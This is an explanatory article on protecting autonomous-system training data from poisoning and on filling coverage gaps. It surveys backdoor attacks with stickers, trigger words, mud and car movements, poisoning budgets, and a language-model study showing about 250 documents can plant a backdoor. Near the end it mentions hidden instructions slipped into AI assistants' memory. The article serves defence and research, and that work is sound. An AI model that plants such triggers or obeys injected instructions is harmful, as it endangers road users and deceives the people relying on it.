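# Curating training data for autonomous systems against poisoning and for robustness

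## What training data do in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, delivery drone or warehouse robot arm, that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person directing each one. Engineers write some of its behaviour by hand as rules and formulas. The rest comes from training data, such as camera footage with labelled objects, logs of people driving, recordings of a robot arm under human control, and scenes from a simulator. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model, often millions or billions of numbers, until the model's outputs fit those examples. For instance, a model learns to recognise stop signs from pictures that people have labelled "stop sign", rather than from a handwritten description.

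A machine trained on examples has two weaknesses. Anyone who can alter the examples can alter its behaviour, and it may respond badly to situations the examples don't cover. Deliberately altering training data is called data poisoning. Data curation, which means selecting, protecting, cleaning and adding to the data, has to address both weaknesses.

### From sensors to steering

As a driverless car approaches a stop sign, its cameras record the sign's colour and lettering. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Radar tracks the speed of other vehicles and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust, according to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the American robotaxi company Waymo.

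*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design stage by stage. The software first compares the sensor readings with a stored map to find the car's position. Perception then turns pixels and laser points into a list of objects, such as a stop sign thirty metres ahead and a cyclist on the left. Prediction estimates the cyclist's path over the next several seconds. Planning picks a trajectory, here one that ends at the stop line, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

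Perception is the stage that depends most plainly on learning, since no one has managed to write rules that recognise a cyclist in the rain. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri also found learned models in planning and increasingly in control, where neural networks now often supplement or replace fixed feedback formulas. They point out that each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, with little or no human oversight. If the sign detector mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the planner and controller can both work correctly and the vehicle will still drive through the junction without stopping.

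Some cars also have a detailed map that may already contain the stop sign, though it won't contain a temporary one that a road crew put up this morning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. According to the company's later account, the layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law. This check should stop many bad manoeuvres, but it can catch a misread sign only if it has evidence about the sign besides the misreading.

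### Policies that learn the whole path

*Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists the usual drawbacks of hand-built stages: errors accumulate from one module to the next, the modules are trained towards mismatched goals, and the whole system handles rare situations poorly. The alternative is an end-to-end policy. A policy is the learned function that maps what the system observes to what it does, and an end-to-end policy covers every step from sensor readings to driving commands or a planned path. Because the whole network is trained together, an error in the final steering angle leads to adjustments even in the layers that process raw pixels. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network.

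The label "end-to-end" covers a range of designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, applies it to any system whose learned parts are trained around the final driving behaviour, even if perception and prediction remain recognisable inside. Waymo rejects the pure form, which goes straight from pixels to steering, because engineers cannot easily see how such a system reaches a decision. Its own model is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road features for other software to check. The choice of design affects where a curator can see the effects of bad data. An engineer can test a modular car's sign detector alone, but a pure end-to-end car may have no separate sign detector, so the fault may become visible only when the car fails to stop.

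The newest policies add language. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form in one line:

aₜ = H(F(x))

Here x is everything the system receives at time t: images, perhaps lidar points, the car's own speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is a large vision-language model that fuses these inputs, and H is an output stage that turns the result into an action aₜ. The action can be a series of points for the car to pass through, a set of steering, throttle and brake values, or text that other software translates into motion. In some designs, the language model's output only guides a faster planner.

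VLAs are now used outside the laboratory. The Chinese carmaker XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis* describes Nvidia's open driving VLA, which other firms can compress and build into their cars. This change matters for security because training data can now tie words, among other inputs, to an action.

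### Learning from recorded actions

Most policies begin with imitation learning. The training set D holds pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that a competent driver or operator took. One recorded run of a task or a drive, with all its observations and actions, is an episode, or a demonstration if a person performed it. Training looks for parameters θ that bring the policy's action close to the recorded one:

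minimise over θ: Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

The function ℓ measures the error, for instance the squared difference between two steering angles. The observation can include more than an image. One early design, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites, maps an image, the car's measurements and a command such as "turn right" to an action.

Nothing in this objective refers to safety. The recorded action is the only standard of correctness, so the policy copies good habits and bad ones alike. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that imitation gives a natural driving style in common traffic and weak performance in rare cases, where examples are sparse or absent and human drivers themselves react inconsistently. (Small errors can also compound, because each one carries the machine further from anything in the recordings.)

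Reinforcement learning replaces the copied action with a score. Each step earns a reward r, say for keeping a safe distance, and training seeks the policy with the highest total. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy has only a fixed log of observations, actions, rewards and next observations to learn from:

maximise over θ: E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], estimated from the log alone

The discount γ, a number just below 1, gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. The expectation E is over the drives that the new policy would produce, but the log shows only what earlier drivers did. The value of a manoeuvre that nobody tried is a guess, so offline methods usually penalise policies that stray far from the logged actions. Poisoning can alter the rewards in such a log as well as the actions. For example, a high reward attached to a genuine recording of a near miss teaches the policy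 to drive dangerously.

Driving companies mostly describe interactive training, in which the policy tries out actions in a simulator. This reduces the influence of any single recording, but training still depends on data. Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the automated critic that grades the driving on one shared foundation model. A flaw in that model's training data could in principle affect both the driver and the tools that test it.

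### Poisoned data

Formally, the developer means to train on D. The attacker supplies a set P of altered examples, and the developer unknowingly trains on

D′ = D ∪ P, with |P| ≤ k

The budget k caps how many examples the attacker can plant. If the attacker can overwrite existing records, D′ is D with up to k examples replaced. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples, |P| / |D′|. The same k gives a high rate in a small robotics dataset and a very low one in a carmaker's large archive. Training then proceeds as normal. The objective is a sum over examples, and poisoned examples contribute to it in the same way as clean ones.

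*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates three aims that attackers can have for P. Availability poisoning degrades the model on everything, so that a stop-sign detector, for example, misreads signs of all kinds. Ordinary testing usually exposes this. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as the stop sign at one junction. A backdoor makes the detector misread any stop sign that carries a trigger, such as a certain sticker, and read all others correctly. In a robot, the trigger can also be a word in the instruction, an object on the table or a movement.

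Backdoors are the most demanding attacks to carry out, because the attacker must gain access to the training data and later present the trigger to the trained system. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack in the literature that requires both.

Checking labels is a limited defense against poisoning. In the crudest attacks the label is wrong, as when a picture of a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", and a human checker would spot it. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the image but has no control over the label, which still looks correct to a checker. This situation arises wherever outsiders can contribute recordings and the developer labels them. In imitation learning the recorded action serves as the label, and it is much harder to judge whether a slight swerve was wrong than whether a stop sign is labeled correctly.

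Evasion attacks leave the training data untouched and change only the input while the system is in use. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a classifier to read it as 80. Screening the training set would not have detected this attack because the data had not been tampered with. To fool a model trained on clean data, an attacker must find a pattern that exploits errors the model already makes, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first and trains the model to make an error when it appears, so the trigger can be as ordinary as a yellow sticky note.

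### Missing data

Robustness here means the ability to keep working when inputs are unusual. Unusual inputs fall into several overlapping categories.

Sensor corruption spoils the reading itself, as when there is fog, glare or dirt on a lens, or a truck hides half the sign. Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from those in the training data, as when a detector trained on Californian streets meets Swedish signs or snow. The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Examples from Waymo's two accounts include a vehicle on fire in the road ahead and a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. Some inputs are deliberately misleading, including the mirror and the fake pedestrians on electronic displays and dirt-like road patterns that Gupta and Passerone describe. The road patterns pulled a lane-keeping system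 to the left.

Defending against poisoning and building robustness are therefore different tasks, and a developer can do one well and still fail at the other. Poisoning adds harmful examples to the training data, and the developer has to find and remove them. Poor robustness usually comes from gaps in the data, which the developer has to find and fill, although a weak sensor or too small a model can also cause it.

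### One detector, two failures

One experiment shows both failures with the same sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a standard object detector on 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They then trained backdoored versions by pasting a small image onto training signs and changing the labels. One trigger was a yellow square the size of a sticky note. In one variant, the poisoned signs received a random wrong label. Average accuracy was as follows:

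| Detector | Ordinary signs | Signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The first row shows a robustness failure. No one attacked the honest detector, yet it lost eight points when a sticker appeared, presumably because few signs in its training data had one. The second row shows poisoning. A picture of a stop sign with a yellow square on it would probably help the honest detector if it were labeled "stop", but the same picture with any other label builds the backdoor.

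A second variant aimed to make the detector read stop signs as speed limits when they carried a yellow square. The detector kept 89.3% average accuracy on ordinary signs but read 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Gu and colleagues also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence. A customer who checks only average accuracy on clean images would accept this model, since a clean test set never contains the trigger. However, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a class-by-class check might have revealed.

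The attackers in this experiment controlled the whole training process, so it shows what poisoned examples can teach a detector to do but gives much less evidence about how easily an outsider could insert them into the training data.

To describe either failure, testers need to measure performance separately on ordinary inputs and on triggered inputs (for poisoning) or unusual ones (for robustness). For robot policies, *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the share of clean episodes in which the robot completes its task and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered episodes in which the attack makes the robot fail.

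Attack success rate has no settled definition, and the differences are large enough to mislead. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), which repeated the random-label attack on traffic signs, defined it as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy, and reported 99.2%. The same formula gives about 9% for the honestly trained detector in the table, even though no attack took place. The definitions differ more when a policy often fails without an attack. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a small VLA on a few poisoned episodes and tested it on a real robot arm. It completed about 50% of pick-and-place runs under ordinary prompts and none when the prompt contained the trigger word. If the trigger had had no effect, counting every failed triggered run as a success for the attacker would still have given a rate near 50%, while the *Fine-Pruning* formula would have given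 zero.

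## Work out who could poison the data and how much they would need

A threat model is a written account of who could attack a system, what they could change and what they would need to succeed. Developers write one before they choose defenses, because nobody can check every recording with the same care. For poisoning, the hardest part to estimate is how much data an attacker would need to poison. An attacker who needs to poison a tenth of the training set is much easier to keep out than one who needs to poison three recordings, and published experiments have used both amounts.

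### List everyone who can write to the data

The easiest way to list who could poison the data is to trace each file back from the training run. Anyone who could have changed a file at any point, from recording through labelling and any conversion, trimming or merging, belongs on the list. Suppliers of simulator objects and pretrained models also belong on it, because their choices can affect the policy without appearing in any recording.

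For each entry, the developer notes which parts of an example that person could alter (image, instruction, action, reward or label), how many examples they could alter before anyone looked, and whether they could later present a trigger to the finished machine. A first draft for a company that makes both cars and robot arms might look like this:

| Who can write | What they can change | How a trigger could reach the machine later |
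|---|---|---|
| Passers-by near a fleet vehicle | What the sensors record, but not the labels | They come back with the same object |
| Teleoperators and test drivers | Observations and actions in their own episodes | They work near the machine |
| Labelling firms | Labels, and sometimes whole files | An accomplice drives or stands near the car |
| Contributors to public datasets | Whole episodes, including the instruction | Someone puts the trigger word in an instruction |
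| Suppliers of simulator objects | How things look and move in synthetic scenes | A real object resembles the simulated one |
| Suppliers of pretrained models | Any behaviour, since they ran the training | Any of these routes |
| The developer's own engineers | Any record they have permission to edit | Any of these routes |

A labelling firm could realistically poison the data. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by a malicious one. The paper points out that the well-known driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit Scale AI with their labelling, and that BDD100K used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The attacker in the paper can edit the recorded actions and rewards but knows nothing about the training algorithm. That edit access is generous, since a firm that only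 draws boxes around cars cannot change a steering angle. What a labeller can change depends on which files the developer sends out and which fields the developer accepts back.

People with no obvious way to present a trigger still belong on the list. Availability and targeted poisoning need no trigger, and a backdoor attacker can choose one that appears without their help. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used traffic cones and patches of brown mud as triggers. An attacker who relied on mud could not control when or where the car failed, but would not have to be near it.

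*State Backdoor* describes a backdoor attack triggered by a robot arm's starting position. The attacker must edit the training data and later put the arm into that position, so the attacker in the paper is a maintenance technician. A technician could also break the arm directly, so the backdoor's main advantage would be that the failure looks like a software fault.

Keeping the model secret gives limited protection. *State Backdoor* chose its trigger with a stand-in model, without access to the one under attack, and swapping one stand-in for another changed the results by less than 5%. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the attacker knows which lane detector the victim will use, but that may not be hard to find out if the product is built on a public model.

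An entry can be short. For a firm that downloads community recordings, it might read: "Any registered user can upload complete episodes. We import them in batches of about fifty and watch two or three from each. Customers type the instructions, so any customer could enter a trigger word." This entry still needs an estimate of how many bad episodes an attacker would need to poison the model.

### Three poisoned episodes on a real robot arm

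Bühler and Schutera made the most direct measurement by poisoning smolVLA, a small open VLA. They ran it on the SO-101, a cheap robot arm with one camera overhead and another on its wrist. The task was to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. An experienced operator recorded 400 episodes of 15 seconds each. They used 320 for training and held back 80 for testing.

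The researchers first trained a base model on the clean episodes. They then trained three copies of it further, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes to the 320 clean ones. The poisoned episodes linked a trigger word in the instruction to one fixed arm position unrelated to the task.

Each copy then ran 120 trials on the real arm, 30 without the trigger word and 90 with it. The trials used three wordings of the instruction, each given ten times without the word and ten times with it in each of three positions (front, middle and end). A trial counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

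| Poisoned episodes added | Success with the trigger word | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | about 50% |
| 1 | 6.7% | about 50% |
| 3 | 0% | about 50% |

The trigger word worked in all three places, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the front. The robot failed differently with one poisoned episode than with three. Bühler and Schutera compared the predicted joint angles with the 80 held-back recordings, on a scale where 1 is the best match of any condition and 0 the worst. With one poisoned episode, the triggered score stayed at 0.94, the same as for ordinary instructions, and the arm moved in roughly the right way but fumbled the task. With three, the score fell to 0.17 and the arm went to the fixed position. The fumbling may be harder for a defender to notice, because this robot failed half its ordinary runs anyway.

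The trigger word reduced success even for the unpoisoned copy (top row of the table), from about 50% to 27.8%. That copy had never been trained on the word, so presumably the unfamiliar token interfered with its handling of the instruction. The one poisoned episode therefore accounts only for the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, or from 25 successes in 90 to 6, which is still a large effect.

The results also call for caution because each row rests on a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck. Thirty trials without the trigger word are too few to show that poisoning left ordinary performance untouched, because 15 successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Bühler and Schutera stress that they tested one robot, one task, one trigger word and one kind of sabotage. Still, the experiment shows that a handful of poisoned episodes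 can be enough when the dataset is small, as many robotics datasets are.

### Making a robot do the attacker's task

Making a robot carry out an attacker's chosen task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this harder attack on four VLAs in LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations so that the robot would pick up a certain object whenever it was in view and place it on a plate, whatever the instruction said. The robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered runs on average, and their success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 3.8 percentage points.

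These attackers did more than supply data, though. They used a copy of the model to tune the trigger object's appearance and placement, then ran the fine-tuning themselves with a method designed to protect the backdoor. On the threat-model list, they resemble a malicious supplier of pretrained models more than a contributor of recordings. They measured the effect of each advantage in one of their 16 combinations of model and task group. The full method succeeded in 86.4% of triggered runs. With the tuned object but a single, shared fine-tuning step, the success rate was 68.8%, and with an untuned object it was 20.4%. Of these figures, 68.8% is the closest to what an outsider with a copy of a public model might achieve, but the experiment was not designed to test that case.

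An earlier attack succeeded much less often when less of the data was poisoned. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that existing attacks on VLAs mostly made the task fail or froze the robot. Its own attack made the robot follow a chosen sequence of actions when an object and a phrase appeared together. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, it succeeded in 58.4% of simulated runs across three VLAs. Huang and colleagues re-ran the method at 1% and got 15.5% across the four VLAs they tested. On OpenVLA, the one model in both studies, success was about 75% at the higher rate and 11% at the lower. The trigger objects and target actions also differed between the studies, so the poisoning rate may not explain the whole gap.

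Both teams also tested on real hardware. Li and colleagues reached 50% with one VLA on a Franka arm. Huang and colleagues trained a policy on four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones, and then put an extra blue cup in the scene. The arm placed the cup on the plate, as the attacker wanted, in 46 of 80 trials, and failed its assigned task in 72 of 80. The cup placements are better evidence of poisoning than the failures, because an unpoisoned robot should not move a cup that nobody mentioned, while the unpoisoned policy failed three trials in eight even without the cup.

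The same question applies to the starting-position attack. *State Backdoor* recorded 100 examples of each of five tasks on a real SO-101 arm and poisoned 10% of them, about ten per task. Across five models, the arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of the runs that began in the trigger position. But the paper doesn't report how often an unpoisoned model fails from that position, so an unknown share of the failures could come from the unusual position itself.

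### Triggers on the road

Attacks on driving software have mostly used more poisoned data and less hardware. Liao and colleagues added realistic mud or cones to training images for four lane detectors and changed the lane labels to match the attack. Depending on the version, the attack was meant to make the detector miss the lanes, shift them sideways or rotate them. With 10% of the images poisoned, success rates on a dataset of busy urban roads ranged from 65% to 82%, measured as the share of lanes that vanished or of lane points that landed where the attacker wanted them.

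They also photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and by night, and the attack worked on 57% of 100 images. The detector was not steering a car at the time. The 57% is a rate of misread images and is weak evidence of how often a car would leave its lane, because a full system may have a map, other sensors and several frames in which to recover.

Chen and colleagues used the movement of other cars as the trigger. If two vehicles passed the poisoned car at the same moment, for example, it would suddenly turn left. The scene doesn't look tampered with, and attackers can activate the trigger just by driving. With 10% of the recorded drives poisoned, the car failed to reach its destination in 56% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the manoeuvre and the difficulty of the map. Without the trigger, the poisoned car failed in 0% to 34% of runs.

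The attackers added more data than the stated 10%, because they matched the poisoned drives with an equal number of harmless look-alikes to stop the backdoor from activating when, say, only one car went past. A defender estimating how much an attacker must upload should count both kinds.

All of these tests ran in a simulator that gave the driving policy a ready-made description of nearby traffic instead of raw camera or lidar data. The attack also depended on the learning method. On the hardest maps, an agent trained by plain imitation failed 31% of runs with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect on that agent.

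An attacker can also make language part of the trigger. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, poisoned a model that answers questions about driving scenes. The trigger combined graffiti on a wall with a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. The model gave the attacker's answer to 75% of triggered questions when 2.5% of the training data was poisoned, and to all of them at 10%.

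Graffiti was a much weaker trigger than translation. Averaged over three poisoning rates, backdoors that used graffiti alone succeeded 30% of the time on the smaller of two models and 11.7% on the larger, while those that used translation alone succeeded 85% and 95% of the time. This suggests that the threat model should focus more on people who can choose the language of a question, including every passenger, than on people who can paint graffiti. All the success rates for individual models are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a test of as few as 20 triggered questions, so small differences between them mean little. The models only answered questions, and their answers did not control a vehicle.

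| Study | System | Data poisoned | Trigger | Result with the trigger | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | One VLA, one task | 1 or 3 episodes added to 320 | Word in the instruction | 6.7% or 0% task success (27.8% unpoisoned) | Real arm |
| Huang and colleagues | Four VLAs | 1% of demonstrations | Object in view | Attacker's task done in 78.2% of simulated runs, 46 of 80 real ones | Simulation and real arm |
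| Li and colleagues | Three VLAs | 4% of demonstrations | Object plus phrase | Attacker's task done in 58.4% of simulated runs, 50% of real ones | Simulation and real arm |
| *State Backdoor* | Five robot policies | 10% of 100 recordings per task | Starting position | 89.5–98.3% task failure | Real arm |
| Liao and colleagues | Four lane detectors | 10% of images | Mud or traffic cone | 65–82% on urban test images, 57% on new photographs | Photographs of real cones, no vehicle |
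| Chen and colleagues | Offline driving agents | 10% of drives, plus look-alikes | Movement of two cars | 56–100% of trips fail | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Two driving question-answering models | 2.5–10% of examples | Graffiti plus translated question | 75–100% attacker's answer | None |

The results column mixes several definitions of success, so its percentages can't be used to rank the attacks. The robot-arm rows deserve the most weight when assessing a real product, because those attacks worked with real cameras, motors and changing light. The table has no equivalent physical tests for road vehicles.

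### Number or share

Everything so far has described poison as a share of the dataset. If that is the right measure, size is a defense. An attacker who needs a poisoning rate p among N clean examples must plant

k = pN / (1 − p)

examples, so ten times as much clean data means ten times as much work. If a fixed number is enough, k stays the same however large N grows, and a carmaker's huge archive is no safer than a student's project.

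For language models, the evidence suggests that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. A joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The attack worked equally well across model sizes, which Bühler and Schutera give as 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "absolute count, not relative proportion, is what matters".

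None of the experiments in the table can show that this also holds for robots, because none changed the number of poisoned examples while holding their share fixed, or the reverse. The smolVLA experiment kept 320 clean episodes, so going from one poisoned episode to three raised both the number and the share. The lane-detection study has the same limitation. Its 1% test used 177 poisoned images and succeeded 64% of the time on one detector, and raising the rate to 10% added only ten percentage points. The first 177 images evidently accounted for most of the effect, but nobody repeated the test with the same images in a much larger training set.

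Documents and episodes also aren't equivalent units, because a document is one piece of text, while an episode contains hundreds of observation-action pairs. Episodes in the community collection of LeRobot, the open robotics platform used in the smolVLA experiment, average about 460 frames. At that length, three poisoned episodes would contain about 1,400 training pairs, although many would be nearly identical. Robot developers also tend to fine-tune a pretrained model on a small set of recordings, and training may repeat each one many times.

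The amount of poison needed probably also depends on the attacker's goal. Three poisoned episodes were enough to stop an arm from working, but the drop from 75% to 11% on OpenVLA suggests that steering a robot through a whole task takes more poison or a cleverer attack.

Bühler and Schutera applied their poisoning rate to the LeRobot collection, which held 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. They rounded the rate, 3 in 323, to 1% and estimated that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes. The unrounded rate would give about 215. The average dataset in the collection has about 48 episodes, so 230 would fill roughly five datasets of that size. One determined contributor could upload that many, and Bühler and Schutera note that the attack needs no robot and no new recordings.

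If the fixed number holds for robots, an attacker needs three poisoned episodes. The two assumptions give numbers that differ by a factor of more than 70 for this collection, and by much more for a large fleet archive. Training on 320, 3,200 and 32,000 clean episodes, with the same three poisoned ones each time, would settle the question by showing whether the backdoor fades. Until someone has done this, a developer should plan for the smaller number and not count the size of the dataset as protection.

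### Real incidents

In all the attacks above, researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves. None of these studies reports an outsider poisoning the data of a working car, drone or robot. That is weak evidence that it has never happened, since a crash investigator could find poisoning only with access to the training data and some reason to suspect it.

The closest real cases involve language models. Bühler and Schutera cite one in which text planted across the internet affected the chatbot Grok. ITPro reports that Microsoft examined links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 attempts by 31 companies to slip hidden instructions into AI assistants so that the assistants would recommend their products. Those instructions target an assistant's memory while it is in use, not its training data. Still, they came from ordinary businesses seeking a commercial advantage, a motive that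 a threat model limited to saboteurs would leave out.

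## Choose what to collect and which recordings to train on

Once developers know who could have altered their data, they have to decide which data to use. A fleet of cars records far more than anyone could train on, and nearly all of it is uneventful, so driving companies put most of their effort into finding rare events. Robotics teams often have only a few hundred demonstrations of a task, from operators of varying skill, and mainly have to decide which ones to leave out.

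### Count what the data cover

The operational design domain is the developer's written statement of the roads, weather, speeds and tasks that a system should handle. To turn it into a coverage table, the developer picks a few factors, lists the values each can take, and counts the recordings for every combination. Part of the table for a city delivery van might look like this, with invented counts:

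| Events recorded | Clear, day | Clear, night | Rain, day | Rain, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 41,200 | 9,800 | 3,100 | 640 |
| Cyclist | 12,500 | 1,900 | 410 | 12 |
| Roadworks | 5,300 | 720 | 260 | 31 |
| Animal on the road | 85 | 40 | 3 | 0 |

An empty cell matters only if the van will drive in those conditions. Each cell should count separate events rather than frames, because a camera running at ten frames a second records 200 frames of one cyclist in 20 seconds. It also helps to note how many vehicles or contributors supplied the recordings in each cell. An attacker who supplied ten of the twelve rainy-night cyclists would control most of what the van learns about them, however large the rest of the archive is.

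No fleet can record every combination of conditions. Four kinds of weather, three of light, four road types, eight objects and six manoeuvres give 4 × 3 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 2,304 combinations, and a sixth factor with five values would raise that to 11,520. Pairwise coverage, an idea from software testing, requires only that each value of every factor appear at least once with each value of every other factor. The five factors above have 242 such pairs, and one recording covers ten of them. Since each of the eight objects must appear with each of the six manoeuvres, the minimum is 48 recordings, and a well-chosen set need not be much larger.

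Pairwise coverage misses failures that need three conditions at once, such as low sun on a wet road during a lane change, so engineers add the three-way combinations they have reason to think are dangerous. Pairwise coverage also guarantees only one example of each pair. That may be enough for a test, but training needs a higher minimum, perhaps a hundred events per pair.

Some types of driving remain scarce even in datasets built to cover them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving clips, each 20 seconds long, sorted into 11 scenario types and three road types. Turns make up about 30% of the clips and lane changes 10.3%, but on-ramps only 1.7%, or about 68 clips. Some cities appear only in the test clips, so researchers can check how a model performs on streets it wasn't trained on.

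### Find rare events in fleet logs

Waymo found most of its clips with rules. Its software had already labelled the logs with objects, tracks, map features and predicted paths, so engineers could search for events such as a car cutting across the lane or a closure that changed the route. They also used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted 30% of what it found, which left about 0.03% of the original miles.

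That last figure is a poor estimate of how often rare events happen. The reviewers looked only at what the search had kept, so nobody knows how many events it missed in the other 99.9%. Rules also depend on the labels, so they won't match an object that the detector missed.

*nuReasoning* (2026), another dataset of rare driving events, gave a model written instructions for scoring clips by difficulty and sent those with 5 points or more to experts, who confirmed 81.72%. The final 20,000 clips are still unbalanced, with roadworks taking up a large share and only 0.4%, about 80 clips, scoring 9 or 10. This is probably partly because roadworks stay in place for weeks and every passing car records them, while a dog in the road is gone in seconds. Since mining can leave such imbalances, mined clips need to be counted again in the coverage table.

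Rules find only what someone thought to write down. Searching by model disagreement avoids this limit. The developer trains K copies of the policy from different random starting points, runs them all on the log, and compares where each plans to be a few seconds later:

u = (1/K) Σₖ ‖pₖ − p̄‖²

Here pₖ is the position planned by copy k and p̄ is the average of those positions. In familiar traffic the copies' plans are similar and u is small, while in a strange scene the plans tend to differ and u is larger. Glare and dirty lenses also raise u. The method misses scenes where all the copies make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same bad data.

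Search by embedding finds clips similar to an example. A pretrained network converts each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar lists. An engineer with one clip of a mattress on a motorway can then retrieve the thousand most similar clips from the archive. This works well for objects but less well for behaviour, because a parked ambulance and one about to pull out look almost the same.

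Driver interventions are the most direct sign of failures. When a safety driver takes over, the log shows when the system seemed to need help and what the driver did instead. But interventions are rare, some happen only because the driver was nervous, and they miss mistakes the driver didn't notice.

It is less clear how much the mined clips improve driving. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Waymo's long-tail clips and tested it on other long-tail clips, scoring its planned path against three paths that experts had rated from 0 to 10. The average score rose only from 7.14 to 7.22, about the same gain as they then got from adding more cameras. They did not test the model driving a car.

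Models trained on additional driving datasets had mixed results. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra data helps models built on language models. The best of these, Poutine, used one additional dataset and scored 7.986, but AutoVLA used two and scored 7.556, below the 7.736 of HMVLM, which trained on Waymo's clips alone. The three models differ in their training methods, so the effect of the extra data can't be determined from their scores.

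### Show rare events more often

Suppose a sofa lying in the road appears in 1 of every 50,000 frames. A million frames then contain it 20 times, and a training run that draws frames at random will meet it in 0.002% of its examples. To raise that to 1% of each training batch, the developer gives every sofa frame a sampling weight w, where an ordinary frame has weight 1:

20w / (20w + 999,980) = 0.01, so w ≈ 505

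The run now samples each sofa frame about 500 times as often as before. Over a million draws, 10,000 come from the same 20 frames, which a large network can easily memorise. It may learn to swerve at a particular bridge instead of at sofas. If the frames are consecutive, all 20 could come from two seconds of driving past one sofa.

The developer can detect memorisation by holding back whole events. With frames from five different sofas, the developer can train on four and test on the fifth. A policy that avoids the first four and hits the fifth has memorised scenes. A target of 0.1% would reduce this risk because it would need a weight of only about 50. The developer should also check for false alarms, because a policy trained on sofas 500 times as often as they occur in the recordings may start braking for shadows. Oversampling also repeats any poisoned clip among the 20. If 20 pictures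 are too few, the developer needs more sofas, recorded or generated.

### Quality scores that do worse than chance

Some robot demonstrations teach the wrong thing, and recording whether each attempt succeeded is a simple safeguard. In *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, Bassi (2026) describes a pool of 3,900 machine-generated demonstrations of a simulated arm moving a can, of which only 716 succeeded. A policy trained on a random half of the pool completed the task 36% of the time, while one trained on just the 716 successes completed it 89.2% of the time.

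When developers lack success labels, they often select recordings by signs of skill, such as smooth motion. Bassi tested a published smoothness score that fits a curve to each phase of the movement and penalises departures from it. Training on the half of the pool with the best scores gave a success rate of 24%, a third lower than random selection. Each condition had ten training runs, so the drop is unlikely to be bad luck.

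This happened because the score favoured robots that did very little. In a typical failed attempt, the gripper hovered in place, opening and closing without placing the can, and a smooth curve fits hovering very well. Successful attempts needed a long sweep down to the can and back, which the curve fitted badly.

A second smoothness score ranked a skilled operator's demonstration above an unskilled one's 95% of the time, but ranking by duration alone did so 96% of the time, because the unskilled operators took about twice as long. Among demonstrations of similar length, the score was right 63% of the time, which is consistent with guessing given so few examples.

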